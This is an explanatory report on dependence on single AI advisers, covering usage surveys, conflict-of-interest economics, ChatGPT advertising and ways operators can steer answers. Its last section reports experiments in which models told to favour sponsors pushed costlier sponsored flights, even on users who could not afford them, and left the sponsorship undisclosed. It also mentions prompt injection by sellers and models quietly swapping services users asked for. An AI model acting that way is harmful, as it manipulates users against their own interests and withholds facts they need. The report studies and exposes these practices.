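# Relying on a single AI adviser: conflicts of interest, concentration of influence and lock-in

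## What does relying on a single AI adviser mean, and how many people do it?

An AI adviser is an artificial-intelligence system that recommends a choice to a person or organisation, or makes the choice for them within limits they set. The most widely used are general-purpose chatbots such as OpenAI's ChatGPT, Google's Gemini and Anthropic's Claude, which answer questions on almost any subject in ordinary language. The company that runs a chatbot has a conflict of interest because it may gain from advice that is not the best for the user. Bank staff and insurance brokers have conflicts of interest too, but a broker advises a limited number of clients on insurance, while one chatbot can advise the same person on insurance, health and work, and hundreds of millions of other people in the same week. How much this matters depends on how people rely on these systems and how many do.

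### Asking, following and delegating

A household might use ChatGPT for three decisions in one month: whether to take a particular mortgage, whether a new medicine is safe to take with an older one, and whether to accept a job offer in another city. Using one adviser for all three makes sense because the salary affects the mortgage, the move affects both, and nobody has to type the facts in again. Products for this already exist. OpenAI's *A new personal finance experience in ChatGPT* (2026) describes a feature that links to accounts at more than 12,000 financial institutions and can read balances, transactions, investments and debts, but cannot change the accounts. One example is a five-year home-buying plan based on the user's finances and Chicago housing data. According to OpenAI's *ChatGPT release notes* (2026), free users in the United States began to get the feature on 2 October 2026,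 four days after the company added personalised summaries of connected health records.

The household can rely on such an assistant to three degrees. It can ask for information, such as what a fixed rate is or which side effects are common. It can follow a recommendation, such as which of two mortgages to take. Or it can delegate, letting the assistant act for it. Since September 2026 OpenAI has offered always-on agents called dots. The user gives a dot a goal, connects the apps it needs and defines what it may do on its own. A dot can now sign in to websites and pay for purchases, although the user confirms every payment, according to Mediasat's *ChatGPT tops 100 million paid users as OpenAI expands dots agents* (2026). Britain's Financial Conduct Authority (FCA) expects retail finance to move the same way. Its *AI and the future of retail financial services (The Mills Review)* (2026) describes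 systems that will "recommend actions, initiate transactions, and execute decisions within agreed parameters".

In practice, these categories overlap. A list of five lenders is information, but it also reflects a choice of which five to include. A user who presses "confirm" sees the item the agent chose but not the ones it passed over, so the user can still refuse, but the agent has already done most of the choosing.

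### Who and what stands behind the answer

Up to four parties can have a stake in an answer. The developer trains the underlying model. The deploying company builds a product on it and writes its instructions. An advertiser may pay for the user's attention, and a seller earns money if the user buys. "Operator" means whichever company runs the adviser and can set its instructions, training, data sources or interface. For ChatGPT, OpenAI is both developer and deploying company.

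Other businesses also build OpenAI's models into their own services. The job site Indeed uses them in a feature that invites people to apply for jobs, according to TechRadar's *OpenAI says it has over a million business customers using ChatGPT*. So an OpenAI model may have helped to send the invitation that led to the household's job offer, and the household may then ask another OpenAI model whether to accept it. The same article reports that the home-improvement chain Lowe's has used OpenAI's models to build an adviser for its shop staff. Some sellers run their own assistants, such as Amazon's Rufus and Walmart's Sparky (S&P Global, 2025), and Sparky runs on ChatGPT. In one announcement, OpenAI describes a user who gets a credit-card recommendation, learns the odds of approval and submits the application, all inside ChatGPT, and it gives the software company Intuit as an example of a partner.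 OpenAI does not say there who, if anyone, earns a fee when the user applies.

The answer comes from a language model, a program that takes a stretch of text and calculates how probable each possible next word is (strictly, each "token", which is often shorter than a word). It produces a reply by repeating this calculation. *How People Use ChatGPT* (Chatterji, Cunningham and colleagues, 2025), a study that came largely from inside OpenAI, describes two stages of training. In the first, the training process adjusts billions of numerical settings, called weights, to make the model better at predicting the next word across an enormous body of text. In the second, the developer decides what counts as a good response and trains the model to produce such responses, for instance by showing it ideal replies or by having another model grade its attempts.

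Two other parts of an AI adviser, the system prompt and the memory, are easier to change than the model's weights. The system prompt is a set of written instructions that the operator sends to the model with the user's question, usually without the user seeing them. The operator can change it by editing the text, without further training. Memory is a store of facts about the user that the product brings into later conversations. OpenAI's finance feature, for example, keeps "financial memories", such as a plan to buy a car or a loan from one's parents, which users can view and delete. Memory makes advice fit the user better, but it is also one of the things a user may have to rebuild after moving to a rival.

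### How many people ask, and for what

Chatterji and colleagues counted more than 700 million weekly ChatGPT users by the end of July 2025, close to a tenth of the world's adults, though they warn that the number of accounts somewhat exceeds the number of people. By December 2026 OpenAI was reporting more than 1.2 billion weekly users, over 100 million of them paying. Google and Meta each claim about a billion monthly users for their assistants, but as TVN24's *Globalny fenomen. Ponad miliard każdego tygodnia* points out, monthly and weekly counts are not directly comparable.

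Independent surveys have measured AI use in the United States, and their wording matters. Pew Research Center's *Americans and AI 2026* (2026) reports that 49 per cent of 5,119 adults said in February that they use AI chatbots, and 24 per cent said they do so daily. In March, Ipsos (2026), polling with the research group Epoch AI, asked 2,021 adults "Which of the following AI services have you used in the past week?" and half named at least one. Weekly use should be lower than any use, and the likeliest reason the two figures are so close is that "AI services" suggests more products to respondents than "chatbots" does. A third survey, SSRS's *AI Usage in America* (2026), put weekly use at 65 per cent by May.

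Most of this use is not advice on a serious decision. Chatterji and colleagues used an automated classifier to sort one message from each of about 1.1 million ChatGPT conversations from May 2024 to June 2025. About 29 per cent fell under Practical Guidance, which covers tutoring, how-to advice, creative ideas, and health, fitness, beauty or self-care. That is roughly 760 million of the 2.6 billion messages users were sending each day at the end of that period. Tutoring alone makes up 10 per cent of all messages, leaving about 19 per cent for the rest of the category. The researchers also classed 49 per cent of messages as "Asking", meaning that the user wants information or advice to be better informed or make a better decision. The classifier's examples include both what to look for in a health plan and who was president after Lincoln, so the 49 per cent is a poor measure of how often people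 seek advice.

The sample also leaves out business accounts and people who had opted out of sharing their messages for training. The choice of sample can change the result substantially. In *How People Use ChatGPT in Australia* (2026), Practical Guidance accounts for only 14.7 per cent of Australian conversations, against 28.8 per cent globally. That study used WildChat, a collection of chats that users agreed to make public, and people probably don't mention their medicines or salaries when they know strangers may read the chat.

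Surveys that ask directly about advice give similar figures. *People readily follow personal advice from AI* (Luettgau, Cheung and colleagues, 2025) cites consumer surveys and usage data for the estimate that up to 20 per cent of users regularly ask for personal advice. In Pew's survey, 20 per cent of all adults (about two in five chatbot users) said they use chatbots for medical advice, and 10 per cent for emotional support or advice.

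The figures for financial advice vary much more. OpenAI says that over 200 million people a month bring it questions about matters such as budgets and investments, but this is the company's own count of a broad category. CNBC's *Turning to AI For Money Advice Has Risks, Top-Ranked Advisor Says* reported Intuit Credit Karma's finding that 66 per cent of Americans who had used generative AI had used it for financial advice. But Intuit sells financial software and is OpenAI's partner in this field. The Ipsos Consumer Tracker put the share below one in five of all Americans, whereas Intuit's figure would imply about one in three even if only half of adults use AI. The Ipsos figure is safer to use.

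Delegation is rarer, and the evidence on it mostly measures people's willingness to delegate. The FCA reports that one in five UK adults are open to AI making decisions for them. In a marketing agency's survey, reported in BetaNews' *Over a third of US adults now use AI every day*, 48 per cent of Americans were willing to trust AI to recommend products and 20 per cent to make purchases. Agents that can make payments became available to ordinary subscribers only at the end of 2026, so low figures from before then may rise.

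Many people use chatbots at work, but it is hard to tell how much this affects decisions. Pew found that 38 per cent of employed adults use them for tasks at work. Chatterji and colleagues classed 35 per cent of work messages as "Asking" and 56 per cent as "Doing", which mostly means producing text. They also found that "Making Decisions and Solving Problems" was among the five most frequent work activities in nearly every occupation. Neither study counted the decisions that followed an AI recommendation. As an example of cautious reliance, a partner at the investment adviser Gerber Kawasaki says in Los Angeles Business Journal's *AI Rewires Wealth Advice* (2026) that staff ask Claude to research stock trends and company valuations, and use it to test their own ideas, but that people make every decision before it reaches a client.

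### One adviser or several

If most people consulted several assistants on each question, a slanted answer from one of them would stand out. The data suggest that people try several but use fewer regularly. In Pew's survey, the shares of adults who have used each of seven chatbots add up to 116 per cent, while 49 per cent use any chatbot, so the average user has used about 2.4. The same calculation with the Ipsos poll's figures for the past week gives about 1.7. For daily use, the only evidence is a tentative figure from a chatbot maker. Inflection AI's *Who's Actually Using Chatbots in 2026?* (2026) gives a median of one.

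An average of 1.7 services per weekly user doesn't show exactly how many people used only one, but it must be at least about a quarter, since everyone else used two or more. PPC Land's *65% of Americans now use AI weekly* reports that in May 43 per cent of adults used ChatGPT weekly and 38 per cent used Gemini. Only 65 per cent used any platform, so at least 16 per cent, again about a quarter of weekly users, must have used both. *Platform Choice, Trust, and Privacy in the Consumer AI Assistant Market* (2026) narrows the range. Among people who name Claude as their main assistant, 51 per cent also rely on another, compared with 38 per cent for Gemini, and the other assistants fall in between. These numbers suggest that somewhere around half of regular users depend on one adviser.

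Some surveys have found greater use of multiple AI tools, but their samples are unusual. The 170 active users in *Beyond Benchmarks* (2026) averaged 2.83 platforms, and the researchers describe them as tech-savvy. In *LLMartini* (2025), which presents a tool for combining several models, 93 per cent of respondents used two or more.

Even these counts probably overstate how often people check one assistant's advice against another's. Someone who asks ChatGPT about a mortgage and Gemini about a medicine uses two assistants but has only one adviser for each decision. *One Is Not Enough* (2026) describes users who combine models within a single task, though its interviewees include engineers, designers and graduate students, who may not be typical. A shopper who checks ChatGPT's suggestion against Walmart's Sparky is still relying on one developer's technology, even though the brands differ.

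### From one household to a wider concern

Dependence on one adviser can lead to lock-in, which can mean two things. Supplier lock-in keeps people with an adviser they would otherwise leave because of switching costs, which are the money, time, data or habits they would lose by moving. Lasting lock-in is a state in which a distribution of power or a set of values becomes very hard to change for a long time. A household that stays with ChatGPT because its financial history is there suffers at most from supplier lock-in. Getting from there to lasting lock-in requires a much longer argument, which depends on six claims.

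1. The operator has a motive, because some answers earn it more than others.
2. It has the means to steer, that is, to shape advice so that users choose what serves the operator or a paying third party.
3. Steering works on users: they follow the advice and fail to notice the slant.
4. Reliance wears down their ability, or their habit, of checking what they are told.
5. Leaving is difficult, even for those who have grown suspicious.
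6. The market concentrates, so that small effects on many separate decisions add up to economic or political influence for a few companies.

Each of these claims can be true or false independently of the others. A motive to skew advice, the means to do it and an effect on users are enough to leave a household with a worse mortgage, whatever happens to the market. Concentration could do damage without any motive, because an unintentional mistake in a very popular adviser reaches everyone who asks. Lasting lock-in would require all six claims to be true, and competitors, courts and voters to fail to undo the result.

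## Why might an AI company want its adviser to favour some answers?

Economists have long studied conflicts of interest in brokers, doctors and other experts who know more than their clients. Their models show how much a client can learn from an adviser with a known bias, and when a payment is large enough to make slanted advice worthwhile for the adviser.

### What a biased expert can credibly say

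The standard model comes from Vincent Crawford and Joel Sobel's *Strategic Information Transmission* (1982). An expert knows the true answer to a question, which is a number between 0 and 1, with every value equally likely. The expert can send the user any message without penalty, and the user cannot verify it before choosing an action. The user's best action equals the truth, but the expert prefers an action that is higher by a fixed amount, b. Each loses more as the action moves further from the one they prefer (in the usual example, the loss is the square of the distance). The user knows b.

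Suppose a household has $100,000 in savings and asks an AI adviser how much of it to put into an investment fund that pays the adviser's operator a fee. The operator would like the household to invest $5,000 more than is best for the household, but not all its savings, because a client who loses too much will leave. On a scale from 0 to 1, where 1 is the full $100,000, the $5,000 difference is b = 1/20.

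The adviser cannot credibly give an exact figure. If the household took every figure at face value, the operator would report $45,000 when the best amount was $40,000. A household that expected this would subtract $5,000, so the operator would report $50,000 instead, and so on without end. Vaguer messages can be credible, but a bias of this size allows at most three of them.

| Best amount for the household | Credible message | What the household then invests |
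|---|---|---|
| $0 to about $13,000 | "Low" | About $7,000 |
| About $13,000 to $47,000 | "Medium" | $30,000 |
| About $47,000 to $100,000 | "High" | About $73,000 |

The household invests the midpoint of each range because that is its best guess. If the best amount is $10,000, the operator would like the household to invest $15,000. Saying "medium" would lead the household to invest $30,000, which is $15,000 too much even for the operator. Saying "low" leads it to invest about $6,700, which is about $8,300 too little, so the operator truthfully says "low". Each cut-off lies where the operator is indifferent between two neighbouring messages. When the best amount is $13,300, for instance, the operator would like $18,300, which is halfway between the $6,700 invested after "low" and the $30,000 invested after "medium".

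This condition makes each range longer than the one below it by 4b, or $20,000 here. Four ranges would need at least 0 + 20,000 + 40,000 + 60,000 = $120,000, which is more than the household has, so there can be at most three. If b is above 1/4, only one range fits, and the household should ignore the adviser. The ranges are narrowest at the bottom because advice to invest little goes against the operator's interest and is easier to believe.

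Because of the lost detail, the household in this example misses its best amount by about $12,600 on average (strictly, the root-mean-square error), compared with $28,900 if it had no advice. If it had trusted the operator, it would have invested only $5,000 too much. The operator also loses from the household's suspicion, so both would gain if the operator could prove that it was reporting the exact truth. An honest or mildly biased operator therefore has a reason to make public promises about its advice.

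Unlike the household in this model, chatbot users usually don't know the size of the bias, or even its direction. Many may simply trust the answer. Their risk depends on whether the operator has enough to gain from abusing that trust.

### When a commission is worth the risk

Let c be the extra payment an operator receives if the user picks a sponsored option over the best one. Let q be the chance that the user detects the slant, and F the future revenue the operator then loses. The expected cost of steering is q times F, so a commission tempts the operator when

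c > q × F.

Suppose the operator earns a $20 commission by steering a user, but would lose three more months of a $20 subscription if the user noticed, so that F is $60. If the chance of detection is 0.2, the expected cost is $12 and steering earns the operator $8. If the chance is 0.5, the expected cost is $30 and steering loses $10. The operator breaks even when the chance of detection is one in three.

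The payment c is how much more the operator earns from one option than from another. If every mortgage lender paid the operator the same commission, the operator would have no reason to favour one lender over another, but it would still have a reason to favour borrowing over waiting.

The inequality also works out differently for a policy than for a single answer. An operator that earns $20 from each of a million slanted sales makes $20 million, but one leaked system prompt could expose all of them. If the chance of exposure is one half, the policy is profitable only if exposure would cost less than $40 million. Losing a year of $20-a-month subscriptions from about 170,000 people would cost that much, and OpenAI has more than 100 million paying users. A large operator therefore risks much more with a crude scheme that a journalist could uncover than with a slant that nobody can prove.

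In Roman Inderst and Marco Ottaviani's *Competition through Commissions and Kickbacks* (2012), sellers use commissions to compete for influence over an adviser who also cares whether the product suits the customer. Commissions are not always harmful in this model, because a seller with lower costs can afford to pay more, and the adviser then sends more customers to that seller. Their *How (Not) to Pay for Advice* (2012) distinguishes wary customers from naive ones. Wary customers take the commission into account, and it can reward the adviser for finding out which specialised product suits them. Naive customers believe the advice is impartial, so sellers can charge them high prices and use some of the proceeds to pay the adviser. The harm from a commission therefore depends heavily on what customers believe about the adviser's pay.

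### How operators earn money

The operator earns the same from a flat subscription whichever mortgage the household chooses. This makes subscriptions the least conflicted source of income, though the operator still has a reason to please users because it gains when they renew or upgrade. Subscriptions cost $20 to $200 a month, according to The Week's *AI: Chatbot answers now come with ads*, but most users pay nothing. Even on OpenAI's latest figures, only about one weekly user in twelve pays.

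Other sources of income depend on what the user does next. *Generative AI Advertising as a Problem of Trustworthy Commercial Intervention* (Qiu and Mei, 2026) collects the companies' own descriptions of their arrangements as of May 2026.

| Assistant | Commercial arrangement |
|---|---|
| ChatGPT | Ads below answers for some users |
| Microsoft Copilot | Ads below the answer, with an explanation of how they relate to the conversation |
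| Google AI Overviews | Ads above, below and, in some markets, within the AI summary |
| Meta AI | Help with shopping; conversations may also shape the ads people see on Meta's other platforms |
| Perplexity | Purchases inside the assistant; advertisers cannot pay to appear among related products |
| Claude | No ads, no advertiser influence on answers and no unsolicited product placements |

Several of these companies have also built checkouts into their assistants. A checkout makes it easy to charge sellers a commission, because the operator can see which conversations end in a sale. Qiu and Mei found no publicly documented product that auctions places inside the generated text.

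An operator can also favour its own products. Google sells phones and Microsoft sells office software, so either company can gain sales when its adviser recommends them. Qiu and Mei call this self-preferencing. A rule that requires operators to label paid advertisements would not cover this, because no one pays for the recommendation.

An AI company can also profit from holding users' attention. An operator that charges for each view of an ad earns more if people ask more questions, and it may earn nothing from a conversation that ends before an ad appears. PYMNTS's *83% of ChatGPT Ad Triggers Don't Exist in Traditional Search* (2026) reports data from the research firm Similarweb showing that, for leading advertisers, the median ad appeared at the seventh or eighth turn of a conversation in May, and somewhere between the fourteenth and the twenty-second by 8 June. OpenAI says that it does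 not optimise for time spent, but its advertising income gives it a reason to.

### Advertising in ChatGPT

OpenAI began testing ads in the United States on 9 February 2026, according to OpenAI's *Testing ads in ChatGPT* (2026), and by 11 August it had added the United Kingdom, Japan, Brazil and several other countries. The European launch followed later that month, according to TechRepublic's *OpenAI Brings ChatGPT Ads to 31 European Countries*. By early November the ads had reached 89 countries, and OpenAI said more than 100,000 advertisers had run campaigns.

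ChatGPT may show ads to adults on the free plan and on Go, the cheapest subscription. OpenAI's help page *Ads in ChatGPT* says that more expensive plans have no ads, and that free users can turn ads off if they accept fewer messages and lose some tools, such as image generation. Labelled ads appear below the answer, and OpenAI is also testing ads that appear while ChatGPT generates an image.

Many ChatGPT users now see ads. Search Engine Land's *Study: ChatGPT ads appear on 26% of commercial prompts* reports that the marketing-software company SE Ranking entered more than 50,000 commercial prompts and found ads on 26 per cent, close to the 29 per cent it had found in Google's AI Mode. Lower-income users may be more likely to see ads, according to an August study described in Communicate's *ChatGPT's first Ads reveal who is seeing them*, as one would expect if people with more money pay for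 plans without them.

An auction decides which ad appears. OpenAI's *Ads in ChatGPT: The Basics*, written for advertisers, describes it as a "relevance-weighted, second-price auction". Usually in such an auction, the system multiplies each bid by a relevance score, and the winner pays just enough to beat the runner-up. Suppose one lender bids $4 with a relevance of 0.5 and another bids $3 with a relevance of 0.9. The second lender wins with a score of 2.7 against 2.0 and pays about $2.22. OpenAI has not published its exact formula. In February it said it would first show the ad most relevant to the chat, but its current page for users lists both relevance and advertisers' bids.

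OpenAI judges an ad's relevance from the current conversation and basic context such as general location. If personalisation is on, it can also use past chats, memories and earlier reactions to ads. Users who turn personalisation off still see ads matched to the current conversation. Advertisers do not see the chats, but a test by the news site 404 Media, described in The Insider, found that they can target people they already know by uploading email addresses or phone numbers for OpenAI to match with accounts. They can show ads to these people only if the list produces more than 25,000 matches.

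OpenAI keeps ads away from conversations about personal health, mental health and politics, and does not accept political advertising. It doesn't name personal finance among these sensitive topics, and it allows some financial firms to advertise. The household from the previous section should therefore see no ad when it asks about combining medicines, but may see one when it asks about a mortgage. Digiday's *Six thousand brands later, ChatGPT ads still have a conversion problem* cites an estimate that the financial sector's share of American spending on ChatGPT ads rose from 2 per cent in April to 13 per cent in September.

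OpenAI says that ads do not influence ChatGPT's answers, that they run on separate systems from the chat model, and that advertisers cannot shape, rank or alter a response. Search Engine Land reports a further assurance that the model does not know when an ad is present unless the user asks about it. If these descriptions are accurate, a lender cannot buy a better place in the answer, but the company could still gradually come to train or design the product for commercial results. NYU Stern Center for Business and Human Rights' *OpenAI's New Business Model* asks how users could trust a model that its developer had trained to bring in advertising revenue. The article offers no evidence that OpenAI has done this. The next section covers tests of how models behave when an operator tells them to favour a sponsor.

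Even ads kept separate from the results can make a service worse. *Adaptive Ad Load Design for Sponsored Search Markets* (2026) describes an experiment in which groups of search users saw different numbers of ads. In the group with the most ads, revenue per user was 43 per cent higher than in the control group, while conversions (purchases or other actions that sellers want, counted across ads and ordinary listings) were 5 per cent lower. An operator that looked mainly at revenue would choose the version with the most ads, even though its users less often found something they wanted.

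### Do separate ads earn enough?

The pressure on OpenAI to bring ads closer to the answers depends partly on how well ads perform when they are kept separate. Maximilian Kaiser of the Vienna University of Economics and Business and Christian Schulze of the Frankfurt School of Finance & Management examined this in a working paper, *Can Advertising Fund Free AI?* (2026). They followed 1,898 online shops from June 2025 to August 2026 and compared ad results at 102 advertisers with full sales tracking.

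Search Engine Journal's *Google Search Ad Visits Out-Earned ChatGPT Ads In U.S.* reports that, in American traffic, a visit from a ChatGPT ad brought in $0.89 in revenue, compared with $2.45 for a visit from a paid search ad. Of the ChatGPT visits, 0.37 per cent ended in a purchase, compared with 1.17 per cent for search. Of the 87 advertisers that bought both kinds of ad, 84 earned less per visit from ChatGPT and 73 made no sales from it.

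Kaiser and Schulze then calculated what a ChatGPT click would have to cost to match the return on search. The median search click in their cost data was $0.72, and multiplying this by 0.89/2.45 gives about $0.26. The best-documented price for a ChatGPT click was $1.72, or 6.6 times as much. That price came from a single account over 15 days, so the multiple is much less certain than the gap in revenue per visit. Search Engine Journal's *ChatGPT Ads Vs. Google Search Ads* reports that another advertiser paid $0.76 a click, which would reduce the multiple to about three.

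The evidence for the revenue gap also has weaknesses. One advertiser accounted for 66 per cent of purchases from ChatGPT ads, although excluding it widens the gap. Advertisers also chose where to spend, so Kaiser and Schulze call the comparison descriptive rather than causal. Kaiser advises Grips Intelligence, which supplied the data, and has received shares in it; the authors say the company played no part in the research. OpenAI told Search Engine Journal that the paper covers an earlier stage of the product and extrapolates from a small sample.

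PRLeap's *ChatGPT advertising delivers more than six times less value for money* (2026), a press release from the Frankfurt School, cites company figures of about $5 per user a year for the cost of free access and about $1 for projected advertising revenue. OpenAI could close part of this gap by showing ads to more people or cutting its computing costs. More of the same ads would probably not be enough, though. TecnoAndroid's *ChatGPT, gli annunci rendono quasi tre volte meno di Google* reports that, at current advertising returns, OpenAI would need more than seven ads for every shopping question to cover its costs.

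The alternative is to make each ad more valuable. Kaiser and Schulze suggest that ChatGPT's ads may be worth little because they appear on cards outside the answer. If OpenAI moved them into the answer, a click could become more valuable, but more users could come to distrust what ChatGPT recommends. In Kaiser and Schulze's data from before the ads launched, 2.21 per cent of visits from ChatGPT's unpaid recommendations ended in a purchase, about six times the rate for ad visits. The gap would probably be smaller for paid recommendations, since the unpaid ones may work well because they fit the user's request. Still, sellers would have good reason to pay more for a place in the answer than for a card below it, which means a larger c in the inequality above.

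OpenAI has not announced such a change. In October it repeated that it labels ads and keeps them separate from answers, but it also said it was exploring "more native ways" for businesses to reach people in ChatGPT.

### Can reputation and competition keep operators honest?

The best argument against worrying about these motives is that advice is worth money only while people trust it. OpenAI says that it ranks user trust above revenue, which could also be good business, since a scandal could drive away paying subscribers and the companies that build on its models. Rivals have a reason to look for slanted answers and publicise them. When OpenAI introduced ads, Anthropic ran Super Bowl commercials mocking an assistant that breaks off to sell something, and DT Next's *AI advertising* reports that the commercials brought Anthropic a surge of users.

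The same article makes the case for advertising. When the tests began, only about 5 per cent of ChatGPT users paid, and a small group of subscribers cannot pay for everyone indefinitely. Clearly labelled ads let people who cannot afford a subscription use a better service than they would otherwise get, and an ad relevant to the question can itself be useful. On this view, companies should aim to keep ads from influencing the advice, as newspapers try to do with their reporting.

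Some evidence suggests that users react to advertising. *Optimizing Monetization Strategies for Generative AI Firms* (2026) found that intrusive ads lowered people's engagement with AI tools, although participants preferred an ad-supported service as a compromise between a free one and a subscription. OpenAI reported in March that its ad tests had no effect on its measures of consumer trust, but it did not publish those measures in the announcement. Kaiser and Schulze estimate that ChatGPT sent 6 to 8 per cent fewer unpaid visits to shops after ads arrived. People may have used ChatGPT less for shopping, or they may have clicked on an ad instead of a link. The decline may also not be real, because the simplest version of the estimate has a range that includes zero, and most of the country groups failed a check that their earlier trends matched the European Union's.

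These reactions concern ads that users can see. A slanted recommendation is harder for users to punish, because a household sees how its own mortgage turns out but not the offer it would have received from an impartial adviser. The chance of detection, q, may therefore be low even when the loss is large. If users object to intrusive ads but miss a slant in the answer, an operator could respond to their complaints by slanting its answers instead. A later section examines the evidence on whether people do miss it.

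The future revenue at stake, F, may also be small for the people who see the ads. If a free user costs $5 a year and brings in $1, an operator that loses that user saves $4 in the short run. The user is still worth keeping if they may subscribe later or if advertising becomes more profitable. But the operator has less to lose if a free user leaves than if a subscriber does, so it has the strongest financial reason to be loyal to the customers who pay it most.

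Web search is a discouraging precedent. In 1998 Google's founders, Sergey Brin and Larry Page, warned that search engines funded by advertising would be biased towards advertisers and away from consumers, as Fast Company's *Advertising made the internet accessible. Will it do the same for AI?* recalls. Google then built its business on advertising, and its search division and related services took in $63.35 billion in the third quarter of 2026. That success may mean that people are happy to accept labelled ads in exchange for a good free service. It also means that competition did not give most people a search engine without the conflict of interest that Brin and Page had described.

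A promise to carry no ads removes one source of conflict. City AM's *Why OpenAI and Anthropic are really fighting about ads* points out that Anthropic has less advertising revenue to give up because it relies more on business contracts and subscriptions. Companies can also change their minds. Sam Altman, OpenAI's chief executive, once called ads "a last resort", and The Week quotes a journalist who expects Claude to carry them before long. Users could easily notice a sponsored link beside one of Claude's answers, but they have no comparable way to check whether an operator has biased the answer itself.

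## How can an operator steer advice, and do current models go along?

An operator can bias an answer at any stage from training the model to taking the customer's payment, and the household looking for a mortgage could encounter bias at every stage.

| Stage | What the operator could do |
|---|---|
| Training | Reward practice answers that speak well of its own financial products |
| System prompt | Tell the model to mention a sponsoring lender whenever someone asks about mortgages |
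| Sources | Set the search tool to fetch pages from partner lenders first |
| Questions | Have the assistant ask how soon the household wants to move, because the sponsor is fast, and never ask about fees |
| Order and wording | Put the sponsor first and call it "flexible", while calling a cheaper rival "basic" |
| Omission | Name four lenders and leave out the cheapest |
| Purchase | Put an "apply now" button beside the sponsor's mortgage only |

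A biased system prompt is the easiest of these to write and the easiest to expose, because it is text that an employee could leak or a user could coax the model into repeating. The effects of biased training are stored in the model's weights rather than in readable text, so an outsider can find them only by asking many questions and comparing the answers. Bias in order or omission is hard to prove because every answer has to put something first and leave something out. No assistant can list every lender, so a critic would have to show what an impartial list looks like.

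A model can also favour its developer without anyone intending it, for instance if its training text happens to contain more about that developer's products. *Synthetic gatekeeping in health chatbots* reviews audits from several fields. In one, models ranked AI products from their own developer about 0.2 places higher than the products' test results justified. In another, on computer code, seven models preferred particular providers and sometimes, without telling the user, replaced a service the user had asked for. The review found only two relevant studies of consumer health advice, and neither showed systematic commercial steering.

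Business contracts can affect which sources a model uses. Uberti-Bona Marin, Bertaglia and colleagues (2026), in *If I Had to Buy Just ONE*, point out that OpenAI and Google both have agreements for real-time access to Reddit, and that a deal with the publisher Axel Springer lets ChatGPT use material from Politico and Business Insider. These agreements may well improve the answers, but they also mean that a shopper may get the opinions of whichever publishers have signed a contract.

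### Outside sellers

A lender with no deal with the operator can still try to influence the answer by publishing pages that the assistant is likely to find and repeat. Schneier on Security's *Could ChatGPT Convince You to Buy Something?* (2026) compares this to what website owners have long done with search engines. Consultants now sell the service as "generative engine optimization". BriefGlance's *Pharma's $8B Blind Spot*, for example, recommends it to drug companies as a way to appear favourably in AI answers. The article relies on a public-relations firm's report, so it is good evidence that people sell this service but not that it works.

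Some methods are closer to hacking. A seller can hide instructions in a web page, or in the description of a tool that an agent uses, hoping the model will follow them as if they came from its user. Security specialists call this prompt injection. Advertising can reach agents too. *Ads for Agents* (2026) examines servers that provide tools to AI agents and serve them ads, and it cites earlier work on an attack on web-browsing agents through ads.

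The household may end up with the same bad mortgage whether an outsider manipulates the advice or a sponsor pays the operator to slant it, but the operator's interests differ. Outside manipulation makes the operator's product worse and earns it nothing, so the operator has a reason to fight the manipulation, as search engines fight spam. When a sponsor pays, the operator has a reason to keep the slant and hide it. The distinction is less clear if an operator sells companies a place in the material that its model reads.

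### Telling a model about a sponsor

*Ads in AI Chatbots?* (Wu, Liu and colleagues, 2026) tested whether models obey an operator that favours a sponsor. The April 2026 version covers 23 models and seven kinds of conflict, from recommending an overpriced product to promoting a harmful one. In the main experiment, a system prompt told the model that it was a booking assistant for a flight website and gently encouraged it to favour the site's sponsoring airlines. A user then asked for help with a journey, and the model could choose between two flights on similar schedules. The sponsored flight cost $1,200 to $1,500 and the other $500 to $700, according to *Just Ask for a Table* (Maier, Sopa and colleagues, 2026), which later repeated the experiment. Wu and colleagues ran 100 trials for each combination of model, type of user and reasoning setting (whether the model reasoned in writing before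 answering).

Most models favoured the sponsor. xAI's Grok 4.1 Fast recommended the more expensive, sponsored flight in 83 per cent of trials. The researchers also varied how well off the user seemed, through details such as occupation. Models generally recommended the sponsored flight less often to users who seemed poorer, but 8 of the 23 still did so more than half the time. Only Google's Gemini 3 Pro, at 0 per cent, and Anthropic's Claude 4.5 Opus, at 27 per cent, stayed below 30 per cent.

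Reasoning widened the gap in sponsored recommendations between apparently richer and poorer users. On average, it raised them by about 17.5 percentage points for richer users and lowered them by 9 points for poorer users, though the margin of error for the poorer users includes no change.

A model could have a defensible reason for treating the two groups differently, since an extra $700 matters less to someone rich. To separate this motive from loyalty to the company, Wu and colleagues varied the user's wealth and the sponsor's commission, and estimated the probability of a sponsored recommendation as

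P = σ(α + β × (cₙ − cₛ)/w + γ × r × cₛ).

Here cₛ and cₙ are the prices of the sponsored and unsponsored flights, w is the user's wealth, r is the commission rate, and σ is the logistic function, which converts any number into a probability. α is the model's underlying tendency to recommend the sponsor, β is its sensitivity to the user's loss, and γ is its sensitivity to the company's commission. If the sponsored flight costs $700 more, the fraction in the middle is −0.35 for a user with $2,000 and −0.007 for a user with $100,000. A model with a positive β therefore recommends the sponsor less often to the poorer user.

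Most models responded to the user's wealth, but the size of the commission had no consistent effect. This may be partly because many models already recommended the sponsor so often that the rate could hardly rise. The lack of a consistent effect also suggests that the models were not working out what would earn the company most. The prompt made the sponsored flight a kind of default, which the user's circumstances sometimes overrode. But when the user could afford only the cheaper flight, models still recommended the more expensive one in 21 per cent of trials on average.

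### Interrupting a purchase and promoting a loan

In a second experiment, the user asked the model to book a specific flight with an airline that was not a sponsor. The researchers recorded whether the model brought up the sponsored alternative, whether it described that flight as better, and whether it failed to make the sponsorship clear. The table below shows the percentages for four models with reasoning switched on. In each pair, the first number is for users who appeared poorer and the second is for users who appeared richer. The last two columns count only the conversations in which the model brought up the sponsored flight.

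| Model | Brought up the sponsored flight | Described it as better | Did not make the sponsorship clear |
|---|---|---|---|
| Grok 4.1 Fast | 100 / 100 | 93 / 97 | 38 / 35 |
| GPT-5.1 | 94 / 93 | 18 / 43 | 84 / 81 |
| Gemini 3 Pro | 66 / 93 | 3 / 34 | 74 / 65 |
| Claude 4.5 Opus | 28 or 56 / 50 or 69 | 0 / 0 | 100 / 100 |

Claude has two entries in the first column because the paper's text and table give different figures. The researchers assigned sponsorships at random, so an honest model should have described the sponsored flight as better at most half the time, and less often given its price. Grok described it as better almost every time. Claude never did, but it also never made clear that the flight it had brought up was sponsored, so a model can describe a product fairly and still leave out the fact that would let a user judge the advice.

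None of the models gave false facts about either flight. Most newer ones gave the price, whereas the much older GPT-3.5 left it out in about 92 per cent of cases. Poorer users did not always fare better than richer ones. When using reasoning, Meta's Llama 4 Maverick mentioned the sponsored flight to 53 per cent of poorer users and 31 per cent of richer users.

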